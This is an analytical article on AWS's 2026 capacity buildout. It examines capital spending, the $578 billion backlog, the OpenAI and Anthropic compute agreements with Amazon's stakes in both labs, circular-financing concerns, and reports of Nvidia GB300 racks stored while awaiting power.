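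In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon's purchases of property and equipment rose 68% from a year earlier, while its depreciation and similar charges rose 31%. Those charges will keep rising as new data halls open, even if Amazon stops increasing its spending. AWS will then need to keep growing quickly to hold its margin at 39%.

Depreciation normally starts only when an asset is ready for use, so a server stored in a warehouse until it has electricity reduces Amazon's free cash flow but not AWS's operating income. AWS could have billions of dollars of idle equipment and still report an excellent margin, so the margin is weak evidence for or against the leaked accounts of stranded Nvidia servers.

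### Checking 2027 against the backlog

The backlog can be used as a rough test of Jassy's claim about 2027. AWS sold $125.8 billion of services in the first nine months of 2026. If it sells another $50 billion in the fourth quarter, the year's total will be about $176 billion, and 40% growth would take sales to about $246 billion in 2027. If customers use up the $578 billion backlog evenly over five years, they would pay AWS about $116 billion in 2027, less than half of that $246 billion.

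The even spread is only a guess. Some contracts last longer than five years, and payments under a contract for a data hall that opens in 2028 can't start in 2027. Still, existing contracts would cover nearly all of the $246 billion only if the spread were very uneven.

AWS still has to earn perhaps half of its expected 2027 revenue from on-demand customers, renewals and contracts it has yet to sign, so "largely sold out" can't refer to all of that revenue. This doesn't contradict Jassy, who said only that AWS had sold most of the big chunks of capacity. Many customers pay by use, and most of what they buy never enters the backlog.

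The backlog also leaves out orders that AWS refused, such as the two for its entire 2026 supply of Graviton processors, so actual demand could be much higher. But duplicate requests don't add to the backlog until a customer signs, so it is less likely to overstate demand than a provider's own estimate.

On the October earnings call, Jassy went a little further than he had on the podcast. Millward reports that he said Amazon could see large deals, from hundreds of megawatts up to gigawatts, into 2029. Jassy also said Amazon had planned its capital expenditure for the next eight to ten quarters and was still saving "a fair bit of capacity".

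### How much of AWS is AI

The AI run rate at AWS was just over $15 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about 10% of the AWS total, and more than $25 billion in the second, about 15%. The $25 billion that Jassy quoted on the podcast was the July figure, which was almost three months old by then.

AI made up a tenth of AWS's run rate in the first quarter but accounted for about half of its growth between the first and second quarters. AWS's run rate rose by about $19 billion over that period, and AI contributed roughly $10 billion of the increase.

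Neither of Amazon's two releases for those quarters defines the AI business. It presumably includes accelerators rented through EC2 and the use of models on Bedrock, and Millward quotes Jassy as saying that inference accounts for "well over" half of it. There are at least two uncertainties:

- AI customers also rent storage and ordinary processors, for example to run the software tools that AI agents use. If Amazon leaves these out, the figure understates how much of AWS depends on AI.
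- When a customer uses another company's model on Bedrock, AWS may owe that company part of the payment. The AI figure will be higher if AWS counts the whole payment as revenue than if it counts only its own share.

Amazon gives a separate run rate for its chips business, which also passed $25 billion in the second quarter. The two can't be added together, because revenue from a customer who rents a Trainium chip to run a model probably counts toward both. The chips business also includes Graviton, which is not an AI accelerator. In the first quarter, the chips business had a run rate of more than $20 billion, according to MarketBeat. That was well above the AI run rate at the time, so some chip revenue must fall outside the AI figure.

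Amazon also doesn't publish a profit for AI alone. Jassy said in October that AI margins were "rapidly improving" and were higher than those of AWS's older services at a similar age, but he gave no number. If AI made up 15% of AWS's sales and had a margin of only 10%, the other services would need a margin of about 44% for AWS to reach the 39% it reported. That seems possible for a mature business, so AWS's high overall margin is weak evidence that AI is already very profitable.

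### From $200 billion to $220 billion

In July, Amazon raised its February spending plan mainly because memory chips had become more expensive, according to D'Innocenzio (2026) in *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*.

Suppose a server costs $100,000, including $15,000 for memory. If the price of memory doubles, the server costs $115,000 but does no more work. A company that had planned to buy 1,000 servers must raise its budget by $15 million.

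If higher memory prices account for all of Amazon's $20 billion increase, the extra money bought no additional capacity. If they account for just over half, Amazon had a little under $10 billion left for other things, about 5% of the original plan. The increase is therefore poor evidence that Amazon saw more demand in July than in February. It does suggest Amazon was confident enough in demand to pay the higher prices rather than buy fewer servers.

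Higher memory prices could reduce AWS's profits on capacity it has already sold. A customer who signed in 2025 for computing in 2027 may have agreed to a fixed price, while AWS has to buy the servers at whatever memory costs when it orders them. The backlog would stay the same, but AWS would make less profit on it. How much less depends on whether the contracts let AWS pass on its costs.

The $220 billion is also hard to convert into gigawatts. D'Innocenzio notes that it covers robots, semiconductors and satellites as well as data centers. Most of it goes to AWS, but that could mean $120 billion or $200 billion.

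Amazon spent $43 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $53 billion in the second and $76 billion in the third, or about $172 billion in all. To finish the year at $220 billion, it would have to spend only $48 billion in the fourth quarter, 37% less than in the third. Amazon kept its forecast at "about" $220 billion in October, so it may have made some large payments early, perhaps for racks, or it may slightly overshoot. Jassy expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, so a low fourth quarter would be weak evidence that Amazon is losing confidence.

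### The three-year payback

On the podcast, Jassy defended the investment by saying that Amazon recovers its costs in about three years, which should make the last two years of a typical five-year contract profitable. He said a data center building lasts about 30 years.

Suppose a server costs 100 and brings in 33.3 at the end of each year for five years, after electricity, staff and repairs. Amazon has its money back after three years and receives 167 in total. To find the annual return, one looks for the interest rate *r* at which the five payments are worth exactly 100 on the day Amazon buys the server:

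100 = 33.3/(1 + *r*) + 33.3/(1 + *r*)² + … + 33.3/(1 + *r*)⁵

The answer is about 20% a year, an excellent return for a company that can borrow at a much lower rate. But it depends heavily on when the payments start and how long they continue:

| What happens | Return per year |
|---|---|
| Customer pays for five years, on time | 20% |
| All five payments come six months late | 16.5% |
| All five payments come a year late | 14% |
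| Customer stops paying after four years | 13% |
| Customer stops paying after three years | 0% |
| Server earns the same for a sixth year | 24% |

In the two cases of delay, Amazon still receives the full 167, but its money is tied up for longer, so a server that waits six months for electricity is costly even if a customer has already booked it. If a customer leaves early, Amazon loses more than it would from a year-long delay, even if it loses only the fifth year.

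The example leaves out tax, hardware failures and the chance that AWS must cut its prices when better chips arrive. More importantly, it leaves out the cost of the building. If the building, with its power and cooling equipment, costs 67, two thirds as much as the servers, the 167 that the first contract brings in over five years would only cover what Amazon spent on the servers and the building. Any profit would have to come from later customers, who will need new servers.

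If Amazon replaces the servers every five years at the same price and each set earns as much as the first, the return over the building's 30 years is about 10% a year. That return is still respectable, but it depends on demand in the 2040s and 2050s, which no customer has contracted for. Jassy's three years would be a much better result if they covered the building as well as the servers.

AWS's growth forecast provides another way to check the three-year payback. If AWS receives $160 billion of the $220 billion, it needs about $53 billion a year in additional cash to recover that amount in three years. Growth of 40% in 2027 would add about $70 billion to its sales, so AWS would have to keep roughly 76 cents of each additional dollar after running costs. That would be difficult, though part of the 2026 spending won't bring in any revenue until 2028. A three-year payback looks achievable for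 servers that start work promptly, but optimistic for Amazon's purchases as a whole.

Amazon could avoid some of this risk by renting capacity from neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out GPU servers. Jassy argued against this on the October call, saying that a cloud provider's operating margin is about 35 percentage points lower on neocloud capacity than on data centers it leases for the long term. Subtracting that from AWS's 39% operating margin would leave about 4%. If he is right, AWS could relieve its shortage quickly by renting more capacity, but it would make very little money from it.

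### Paying for it

Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion of cash in the twelve months to September 2026, 29% more than a year earlier. Over the same period it spent $210.7 billion on property and equipment, after subtracting incentives and proceeds from property sales, which left free cash flow at minus $42.4 billion. The outflow comes from the speed of Amazon's investment, not from weakness in its existing businesses. If capital expenditure had stayed at the previous year's level, free cash flow would have been about $52 billion.

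Net income is a worse guide to Amazon's finances. It reached $62.6 billion in the second quarter only because of $53.4 billion in pre-tax non-operating income, mostly from an increase in the estimated value of Amazon's stake in the AI laboratory Anthropic. That increase brought in no cash to pay for data centers.

Free cash flow also leaves out the $39.8 billion Amazon paid in the first half of 2026 for acquisitions and for investments such as stakes in private companies, up from $1.7 billion a year earlier. These payments don't count as capital expenditure, even when the money goes to one of AWS's customers. *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) puts Amazon's total investment in Anthropic at about $18 billion.

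Amazon has filled the gap mainly by borrowing. It raised $67.0 billion of long-term debt in the first half of 2026, up from $0.7 billion in the first half of 2025, and ended June with $80.9 billion of cash. Amazon isn't about to run out of money, but it can't double its capital expenditure every couple of years without borrowing more and more.

In early October, the Financial Times reported that Amazon was also seeking to raise money and strengthen its balance sheet by selling about $8 billion of advanced Nvidia chips to investors through a new vehicle, according to KSL's *Amazon seeks to offload $8 billion of Nvidia chips to investors*. Amazon would then lease the chips back. The News International's *Amazon seeks to offload billions of Nvidia chips to investors* (2026) adds that Amazon was still installing the chips and had held talks in the weeks before the report to gauge investors' interest.

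The vehicle would be a separate company set up only to own these chips, which are in more than ten data centers in five American states, according to IT之家's *消息称亚马逊考虑剥离并回租80亿美元英伟达Grace Blackwell AI芯片* (2026). It would sell shares and bonds to investors, buy the chips from Amazon and rent them back. If the rent had to repay the full $8 billion over five years with 6% interest, Amazon would pay about $1.9 billion a year, or $9.5 billion in total.

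How the deal appeared in Amazon's accounts would depend on its terms. If the accountants treated the deal as a true sale, the $8 billion would reduce Amazon's reported capital expenditure and raise its free cash flow, so a sale before the end of December would help Amazon keep to its $220 billion plan. If they treated it as a loan secured on the chips, the cash would count as borrowing, and free cash flow would not change when Amazon received it.

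Amazon would keep using the chips after selling them, so the sale wouldn't reduce AWS's capacity, and the plan is no sign that demand is weak. It does suggest that Amazon wants investors to fund some of its expansion, even though $8 billion is less than 4% of its spending plan for 2026. Depending on the lease, the investors might also take on some of the risk that the chips will be worth very little in five years. Amazon would have less reason to share ownership if it were certain that AWS could keep renting the chips out at good prices for longer than that.

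## Who has bought the capacity

Two AI laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, are the largest publicly known buyers of future AWS capacity. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and Anthropic makes the Claude models. Between November 2025 and April 2026 they agreed to spend at least $248 billion on AWS. Amazon owns a stake in each, so some of the money they spend on AWS may have come from Amazon.

### Three agreements in six months

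OpenAI (2025) announced its first agreement with AWS, worth $38 billion, on 3 November 2025. The agreement runs for seven years and covers hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs. AWS aimed to have all of them in service before the end of 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *AWS and OpenAI agree multi-year partnership worth $38bn*. Less than a week before the announcement, OpenAI had revised its terms with Microsoft, which gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's cloud contracts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI inks $38B AI infrastructure deal with AWS* (2025).

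On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced it was adding $100 billion over eight years. This time it committed to about 2 GW of capacity on Amazon's own Trainium chips.

Anthropic has worked with Amazon since 2023 and was already using more than a million Trainium2 chips when it announced a new agreement in April 2026. Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years and secured up to 5 GW of capacity, with an option to buy later generations of Amazon's chips. When it filed to list its shares in October, it disclosed the exact minimum, which is $110.0 billion from May 2026 to April 2036 (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

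| | OpenAI, November 2025 | OpenAI, February 2026 | Anthropic, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | $38 billion | $100 billion more | At least $110 billion |
| Length | 7 years | 8 years | 10 years |
| Power | Not disclosed | About 2 GW | Up to 5 GW |
| Chips | Nvidia GB200 and GB300 | Trainium3 and Trainium4 | Trainium2 to Trainium4, Graviton |
| Delivery | All by the end of 2026 | Trainium4 from 2027 | Nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026 |

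Neither lab has announced a larger purchase from AWS since. OpenAI (2026) described an expanded partnership on 1 December, but it mainly concerned selling OpenAI's models to AWS customers through Bedrock. Anthropic amended its listing documents on 2 November and raised its minimum commitment to Google from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion, while the figure for AWS stayed at $110.0 billion.

The delivery dates fit Jassy's account of the three years fairly well. AWS was due to deliver a great deal of computing to both labs by the end of 2026, and Trainium4 will take up capacity in 2027 and 2028. The two Trainium agreements total up to 7 GW, or nearly two years of construction at the 2025 pace of 3.9 GW a year. The two labs alone could therefore have bought many of the "big chunks".

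Anthropic's 5 GW will probably arrive gradually, with its $110 billion minimum covering only part of it. OpenAI's $100 billion for 2 GW over eight years is about $6.3 billion per gigawatt per year. If Anthropic used 5 GW for the full ten years, its minimum would come to only $2.2 billion per gigawatt per year, and Anthropic is unlikely to be paying about a third of OpenAI's price. At OpenAI's price, Anthropic's average of $11 billion a year would buy about 1.8 GW. AWS may therefore have set aside several gigawatts that Anthropic has no obligation to pay for. Jassy could reasonably call that capacity sold, but most of its value would not be in the backlog.

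### How much of the backlog the labs explain

AWS doesn't publish a list of the contracts in its $578 billion backlog, so any estimate of the labs' share depends on assumptions. If AWS counts all three agreements at the values in the table and had earned almost nothing from them by 30 September 2026, they make up 43% of the backlog, with OpenAI accounting for 24% and Anthropic for 19%. If AWS had instead earned the money evenly since each agreement began, about $17 billion would no longer be in the backlog, and the labs' share would be 40%.

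The timing suggests that AWS counts the three agreements in its backlog. The backlog stood at $200 billion at the end of September 2025, before the first of them, and had grown by only $5 billion in the previous quarter. Nine months later it had reached $496 billion (Chen, 2026, *AWS backlog reaches US$496 billion; Amazon to double power capacity by end-2027*). The three agreements equal 84% of that increase. If they weren't in the backlog, other customers would have had to start signing enormous contracts in the same nine months to account for the increase.

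It is less clear how firm OpenAI's $100 billion is, because its announcement does not mention a minimum payment. Without that agreement, the two labs would make up 26% of the backlog. Their share could also be higher than 43%, since the $200 billion may have included older commitments from Anthropic.

On the main estimate, about $330 billion of the backlog, or 57%, has no publicly identified buyer. At most $200 billion of this can date from before October 2025, so AWS must have signed contracts for at least $130 billion of it since then. Some of these may be unannounced orders from the labs. But the backlog grew by $82 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when neither lab announced a new agreement, so other customers have probably been buying heavily too.

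Some of these orders are also for Amazon's own chips. Commitments for Trainium and Graviton rose more than twentyfold in the year to the third quarter, according to 鲍. The labs' agreements must account for much of that rise.

AWS depends on the labs more for growth than for current revenue. Spread evenly, the three agreements bring in about $29 billion a year, or 12% of the $246 billion AWS would earn in 2027 if it grew by 40%. That is a large share for two customers, but AWS could survive losing it. The same $29 billion is about 40% of the $70 billion in extra sales AWS needs that year to meet Jassy's forecast. The labs will contribute less than that to growth in 2027 because some of their payments have already begun, but AWS would struggle to reach 40% growth without them.

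### Amazon's stakes in its customers

By the end of June 2026, Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) breaks this down into $8 billion of convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares), bought between 2023 and 2025, and $10 billion of preferred stock, bought in two equal purchases in the second quarter of 2026. Amazon had also agreed to provide up to $15 billion more under a financing facility.

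These investments have produced large paper gains. Amazon valued its Anthropic stake at about $74 billion in an April filing, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic's valuation more than doubled after that. The stake does not give Amazon control, because its preferred stock carries no votes. Most holders of Anthropic's nonvoting Class N common stock are also "strategic business partners", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

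Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion at once and the other $35 billion when OpenAI met certain conditions. It had paid the full amount by August 2026, which gave it a stake of about 5%, according to *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (Lee, 2026).

Amazon has put $68 billion into two companies that have agreed to spend $248 billion on AWS. If Anthropic uses the whole facility, Amazon's investment will reach $83 billion, about a third of that commitment.

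### The circular-financing objection

The objection is that demand is partly circular. Amazon gives money to a lab, the lab uses it to rent computing from AWS, and Amazon reports the payment as revenue. If such payments made up most of the backlog, AWS would have sold out largely because Amazon funded its own customers.

The way the deals work gives this some support. Lee describes the OpenAI investment as a move "to trade capital for AI compute demand and cloud growth". The two parts of that deal were also linked by contract, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Committed $50 Billion to OpenAI*, which cites GeekWire's reading of Amazon's filings. Amazon would not have had to pay the $35 billion if the companies had ended their collaboration agreement first.

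The link is closer still in Anthropic's case. Its financing facility opens up as Amazon meets milestones for delivering computing, according to capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Suppose Anthropic spends one of Amazon's $5 billion investments entirely on AWS. The cash would move like this:

1. Amazon pays Anthropic $5 billion for preferred stock, which doesn't reduce Amazon's free cash flow.
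2. Anthropic puts the money in the bank, together with cash from other investors and from its own customers.
3. AWS provides computing and Anthropic pays for it. At an average of $11 billion a year, the $5 billion lasts about five and a half months.
4. AWS records $5 billion of revenue and removes the same amount from its backlog. If it earns its usual 39% margin, the computing costs it about $3 billion and it reports an operating profit of about $2 billion.
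5. AWS delivers more capacity and reaches a milestone. Anthropic can then draw more money from the facility and go through the same steps again.

After step 4, Amazon has its $5 billion back and still owns the shares it bought for that amount. Providing the computing cost it about $3 billion, so in effect it paid for the shares with computing. This can be a good trade, but AWS has reported $5 billion of sales without any money from an outside customer. If the shares later became worthless, that revenue would have been a poor guide to real demand.

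This can happen only a limited number of times. Amazon's investments since April and the rest of the facility total $25 billion, or 23% of Anthropic's minimum, so Anthropic has to find the other $85 billion elsewhere. The facility also expires thirty months after Anthropic goes public.

### Can the labs pay without Amazon?

Jassy's podcast remark that even $220 billion would leave demand unmet is also a reply to the circularity objection. If he is right, Amazon does not need to finance customers for AWS, because it already has more than it can serve.

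The price of Amazon's shares in Anthropic supports Jassy's statement. A supplier desperate for customers would probably overpay for a stake in one. But Amazon invested $5 billion in April at a valuation of $350 billion, when other investors were offering to invest at more than $800 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Amazon may have negotiated the price earlier, but Anthropic may also have accepted worse terms because it badly needed the computing.

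Still, whether a lab can pay for the computing it wants depends on what its own customers spend. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), and $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The AWS minimum averages $2.75 billion a quarter, or 16% of third-quarter revenue.

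Anthropic has also spent little of its investors' money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, with positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. It could have paid AWS so far without any help from Amazon, so the objection is a weak account of Anthropic's current spending.

Some of Anthropic's revenue passes through Amazon. Cloud marketplaces, including those of Google and Microsoft, supplied 48% of it in the first half of the year. When an insurer or a bank buys Claude through AWS, the money comes from that customer, so only Amazon's own use of Claude is circular. Forlini (2026) notes in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the cloud companies are customers of Anthropic. How much Amazon spends on Claude is not public.

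Anthropic's future payments are more worrying. It has committed about $895 billion to its suppliers, only 12% of it to AWS. Sean reports that $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Its savings can cover that year, but not decades of such payments, so its revenue has to keep growing.

Most of Anthropic's customers pay by use and can leave with little or no notice. The company had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of June, according to Kahn. That is less than the minimum it must pay AWS in an average year. If businesses found a cheaper model, Anthropic's income could fall quickly while its AWS bills stayed the same.

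Anthropic is also spending more of its revenue on computing. It earned $2.07 for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter and $1.72 in the third. One reason is that it spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity, which Rijo reports was significantly more expensive than its multi-year contracts. Paying more reduces profits, but it is good evidence that Anthropic needs the computing, because a lab that rented from AWS only to recycle Amazon's investment would be unlikely to pay extra for more capacity.

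The same test is harder to apply to OpenAI because its announcements with AWS give its commitments but not its revenue. Its two agreements average about $18 billion a year, so Amazon's $50 billion could pay for nearly three years of them. Amazon's money equals 36% of OpenAI's commitments, compared with 23% for Anthropic's latest agreement. OpenAI may well have enough other income to pay AWS, but the objection is harder to dismiss in its case.

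Circular financing can account for at most about 14% of the $578 billion backlog, which is the share the labs would cover if they spent all of Amazon's $83 billion on AWS. The more serious risk is that the labs' own sales may not grow fast enough to fill the data centers AWS has built for them.

### If a lab wants less

Anthropic's contract protects AWS against ordinary changes in Anthropic's plans. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it has to pay the difference, which the contract calls a true-up. For example, if it used only $80 billion of AWS services by April 2036, it would owe the remaining $30 billion. According to Sean, Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to fix it.

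Whether a late data center would count as such a breach depends on details that aren't public. Anthropic's contract with Microsoft is clearer, letting Anthropic cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Anthropic may have less protection against delays at AWS, but AWS has a strong reason to deliver on time because it earns most of its revenue only when customers can use the capacity.

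AWS has much less protection for anything above the minimum. Anthropic has written software that moves work between different chips and cloud providers, and is arranging data centers of its own. Other companies will find the sites and power and run the buildings, while Anthropic leases the computing for $125.2 billion over five years, according to Forlini. If those data centers are cheaper, Anthropic could use far less than 5 GW at AWS and still meet its minimum.

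OpenAI's February announcement describes a commitment to "consume" Trainium capacity but gives no cancellation terms or penalty for using less. The contract may well contain both. Until those terms become public, OpenAI's $100 billion is a less certain part of the backlog than Anthropic's $110 billion.

Minimum payments give Amazon little protection if a customer runs out of money. Amazon would probably prefer to renegotiate with a lab in which it owns a stake, because forcing the lab into bankruptcy could destroy the value of that stake. It might, for example, let the lab take the same computing over twelve years instead of eight. The backlog would stay the same, but AWS would earn the money more slowly while its servers aged.

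AWS could also rent the capacity to somebody else. It would still have the buildings, the power and the chips, though a new customer might first have to adapt its software to Trainium. It is not public whether the labs may sublet capacity they don't need.

How easily AWS could find a new tenant depends on why the old one left. If Anthropic lost its customers to OpenAI, OpenAI would need more computing capacity and might take over Anthropic's data halls. If businesses in general decided that AI was not worth the price, both labs would need less capacity at the same time. AWS would have to fill several gigawatts while demand was falling and its stakes in both labs were losing value.

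## Nvidia servers waiting for electricity

In the autumn of 2026, expensive Nvidia servers were arriving at some AWS sites that had too little electricity to run them. Business Insider reported this in October, a few days before Jassy's podcast came out. One of its articles, by Eugene Kim, is headlined "AWS's CFO joked about the financial toll of AI. An internal recording reveals why."

The report of unused servers worth billions of dollars is consistent with Jassy's statement, because AWS sells working capacity, which a server can't provide without electricity.

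### Emails, a recording and unnamed insiders

Business Insider drew on internal emails from August 2026, a recording of a September staff meeting, and unnamed people familiar with the matter. Sunil (2026), in *Amazon’s $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses*, distinguishes the details in the emails from those given by the unnamed people, and 龙 gives more of the recording.

| What Business Insider reported | Where it came from |
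|---|---|
| AWS expected about $5 billion of GB300 racks in August | Emails |
| It expected about $3 billion more each month "for the foreseeable future" | Emails |
| At least one team had no "clear forecasted path" for getting the racks into data centers | Emails |
| Some sites had floor space but too little power | Unnamed people |
| Free cash flow would stay negative for another couple of years | Recording |
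| Amazon paid for workers' housing in West Texas | Recording |

The claim about power matters most but has the weakest source. 龙 attributes it to the internal documents, but Sunil attributes it to the unnamed people. Those people may well know the sites, but an outsider can't tell how many sites they meant or how much power was missing.

The dollar figures have a better source. The $5 billion in Sunil's headline comes from an email about deliveries that AWS expected, though the headline describes the servers as sitting idle. Some of those racks may have arrived late, and others may have gone into a data center within days.

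The remark about the missing path also calls for cautious reading, because it concerned at least one team at one time. 龙 describes it as a supply chain team, which might not have seen the data hall planners' schedules. Even so, it is a bad sign if a team handling billions of dollars of equipment doesn't know where the equipment is going.

John Felton, the chief financial officer of AWS, made the joke in Kim's headline. At the September meeting, he congratulated Kalyanaraman, AWS's infrastructure chief, on turning the company's free cash flow negative. Kalyanaraman did not dispute it, and Sunil quotes him calling the AI business "hugely free cash flow negative". The exchange is weak evidence about the warehouses, because the racks expected in August and September come to $8 billion, about a tenth of Amazon's capital expenditure for that quarter, and cash flow would have been deeply negative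 without them.

### Early Rack Receipt

The emails describe a new process called Early Rack Receipt. AWS used to take ownership of a finished rack only when it reached a data center, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout*. 龙 says AWS paid slightly later, after installation. Either way, the supplier had to finance the rack until then and bore much of the cost of waiting if a hall opened late.

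Under the new process, the sequence is roughly this:

1. The supplier finishes a GB300 rack.
2. AWS takes ownership before the rack reaches its data center, so it has to pay sooner.
3. If the data center isn't ready, the rack goes to an intermediate warehouse.
4. When the hall has power and cooling, AWS moves the rack in, connects it and tests it.
5. A customer starts using the rack, and AWS starts earning revenue from it.

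SecurityDog (2026) explains in *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* that Amazon agreed to pay earlier because the supplier might otherwise allocate scarce hardware to someone else. Paying earlier goes against Kalyanaraman's own rule, reported by 龙, that Amazon does better the later it spends its capital.

A rough calculation shows why Amazon might break the rule. If a rack costs $4 million and Amazon borrows at 5% a year, storing the rack for three months costs about $50,000 in interest. If the rack would earn back its price in three years, as Jassy says Amazon's investments do, it brings in about $111,000 a month once it is running. Amazon would therefore lose slightly more per rack by leaving a powered hall empty for two weeks than by storing the racks for three months.

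The calculation leaves out ageing, which is probably the larger cost. Nvidia's Vera Rubin family is about to replace Grace Blackwell, the family that includes GB300. A rack stored for six months has six fewer months to earn money before customers prefer something better. Taking delivery early makes sense when the wait is short, but much less sense when it is long.

龙 goes further and argues that Amazon buys chips it can't use so that competitors don't get them. Nothing quoted from the emails supports that motive, and Amazon's wish to secure its own supply is enough to explain the purchases. Either motive would have much the same effect on a rival that wants the same racks.

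Early Rack Receipt also weakens Jassy's argument that a company can wait to buy servers until it knows it needs them. Under this process, AWS owns the servers before the hall is ready, so it would already have paid for them if demand fell during the wait.

### Why the halls were not ready

A site can have room for more racks but lack the power to run them. For example, a finished hall might be designed for 100 megawatts (MW, or million watts) while the local substation can supply only 60 MW. The space for the other 40 MW of racks then stays empty until the electricity company upgrades its equipment.

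A labor shortage is another cause. In the recording, Kalyanaraman said plumbers and electricians were so scarce in West Texas that Amazon had to pay for workers' housing for the two or three years until a project was finished. Every GB300 rack needs pipes to carry coolant, so a site without enough plumbers can have plenty of electricity in its substation and still be unable to run its racks.

AWS also has an internal dashboard with the name "Secured Power at Risk", according to 龙. It covers power that AWS has already obtained on paper but could still lose or be unable to use, for three kinds of reason:

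- **Transmission bottlenecks.** Power stations may generate enough electricity, but the lines to the site can't carry it.
- **Curtailment requirements.** The electricity company can order the site to cut its use when the grid is under strain, so AWS needs batteries or generators if it wants to promise customers uninterrupted computing.
- **Use-it-or-lose-it clauses.** AWS can lose its allocation if the project misses a milestone.

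A deadline for using power can turn a small delay into a large one. Suppose an electricity company allots 300 MW to a site on condition that AWS draws the first 100 MW by June. If the plumbers don't finish until September, the electricity company may give the unused power to another customer. AWS would then have a finished hall and the racks bought for it, but no power to run them.

The dashboard suggests that AWS considers the risks of losing power common enough to need regular attention, and that "secured" power is less certain than it sounds. It doesn't show that AWS has lost any power, since a well-run company would track such risks even if they rarely came true.

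The research firm Bernstein, which 龙 cites, takes a milder view of the mismatch. Permits, cooling, electrical equipment, construction and hardware move at different speeds, so they will seldom be ready at the same time. Bernstein considers some storage unavoidable and thinks the important question is how long it lasts.

### Amazon's reply

SecurityDog reports that an Amazon spokesperson confirmed the company regularly stores finished hardware near its data centers and called this normal practice. TechSpot quotes the phrase "best business practice". The spokesperson denied that Amazon as a whole lacked a plan for installing the racks.

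In 龙's version of the reply, the hardware waits near the site until power is ready. If this version is accurate, Amazon confirmed that some racks wait for electricity and objected only to the suggestion that this was a failure. SecurityDog's shorter version doesn't include a reason for the wait.

The claim that this is normal practice is reasonable as far as storage goes. Thousands of racks can't all arrive on the morning a hall opens, and keeping them nearby lets technicians fill it quickly. But Amazon now owns the racks while they wait and bears the expense, which used to fall on the supplier, so it has a stronger reason to keep the wait short.

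The denial doesn't contradict the email either, because one team can lack a forecast while the company as a whole has one. To settle the matter, Amazon would have to say how long an average rack spends in storage, and its reported reply doesn't give that figure.

### How much power AWS has

Amazon reported adding 3.9 GW of power capacity in 2025, an average of 325 MW a month. It expects to double its total capacity by the end of 2027 but has not published the starting total.

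Cleanview, a research firm that tracks data centers, estimates that Amazon has 13.9 GW of operating capacity, more than any other company, and another 44 GW under development in 16 American states, according to 龙.

If AWS entered 2026 with 12 GW, somewhat less than Cleanview's later count, doubling that in two years would require adding 500 MW a month, about one and a half times its 2025 pace. If Cleanview's operating figure covers only the United States, AWS's worldwide total is higher and it would have to build even faster.

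The 44 GW is a much less useful guide to the next two years. AWS needs perhaps 12 GW of new capacity to meet its target, so even if it succeeds, most of the projects in Cleanview's count will open after 2027. Some may never open. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that models data center construction, has criticised analysts who treat gigawatt-scale announcements as fact and misunderstand how long construction takes. It accepts that projects are being delayed and cancelled, but has also found large ones running on time.

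AWS also has to divide its new power capacity among Nvidia GPUs, its own Trainium chips, ordinary servers and storage. A company can add power at a record rate and still have none to spare at the site where a particular Nvidia rack is due.

### From dollars to megawatts

To compare the deliveries with AWS's construction, we have to convert dollars into racks and racks into power. We assume a GB300 rack costs $4 million and draws 140 kilowatts (kW) when busy. That is just under 2 kW for each of the rack's 72 GPUs, including the power used by each GPU's share of the processors and network equipment.

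The site needs more electricity than the racks alone use, mainly for cooling. Power usage effectiveness is the electricity used by the whole site divided by the electricity used by the computing equipment. Amazon reports a global average of 1.14 for AWS in 2025, so 100 MW of servers needs about 114 MW at the site.

The monthly deliveries then convert as follows:

- $3 billion ÷ $4 million = 750 racks, or 54,000 GPUs
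- 750 racks × 0.14 MW = 105 MW for the racks
- 105 MW × 1.14 = about 120 MW for the site

That is 37% of the 325 MW a month that AWS added in 2025. The same calculation for August's $5 billion gives 1,250 racks and about 200 MW, or 61% of a month's additions.

The price and the power draw are both assumptions, so it is worth seeing how far other values would change the result:

| Price per rack | Power per rack | Racks a month | Site power for a month's racks | Share of AWS's 2025 pace |
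|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 140 kW | 1,000 | 160 MW | 49% |
| $4 million | 140 kW | 750 | 120 MW | 37% |
| $4 million | 120 kW | 750 | 103 MW | 32% |
| $5 million | 140 kW | 600 | 96 MW | 29% |

In every row, AWS was adding at least twice as much power as the new racks needed. If AWS could have used all of that power for the racks, none would have had to wait.

AWS couldn't give all its new power to the GB300 racks because it had promised much of it to others. Anthropic's agreement alone called for nearly 1 GW of Trainium capacity by the end of 2026. If all of that was new and AWS delivered it evenly from late April, it took up around 120 MW a month. The GB300 racks bring the total to 240 MW a month. If AWS adds power at its 2025 pace, that leaves 85 MW a month for every other customer and service. At 500 MW a month, the pace needed to double its power capacity, it would leave 260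 MW. On these figures, AWS's power supply looks tight but not hopelessly short.

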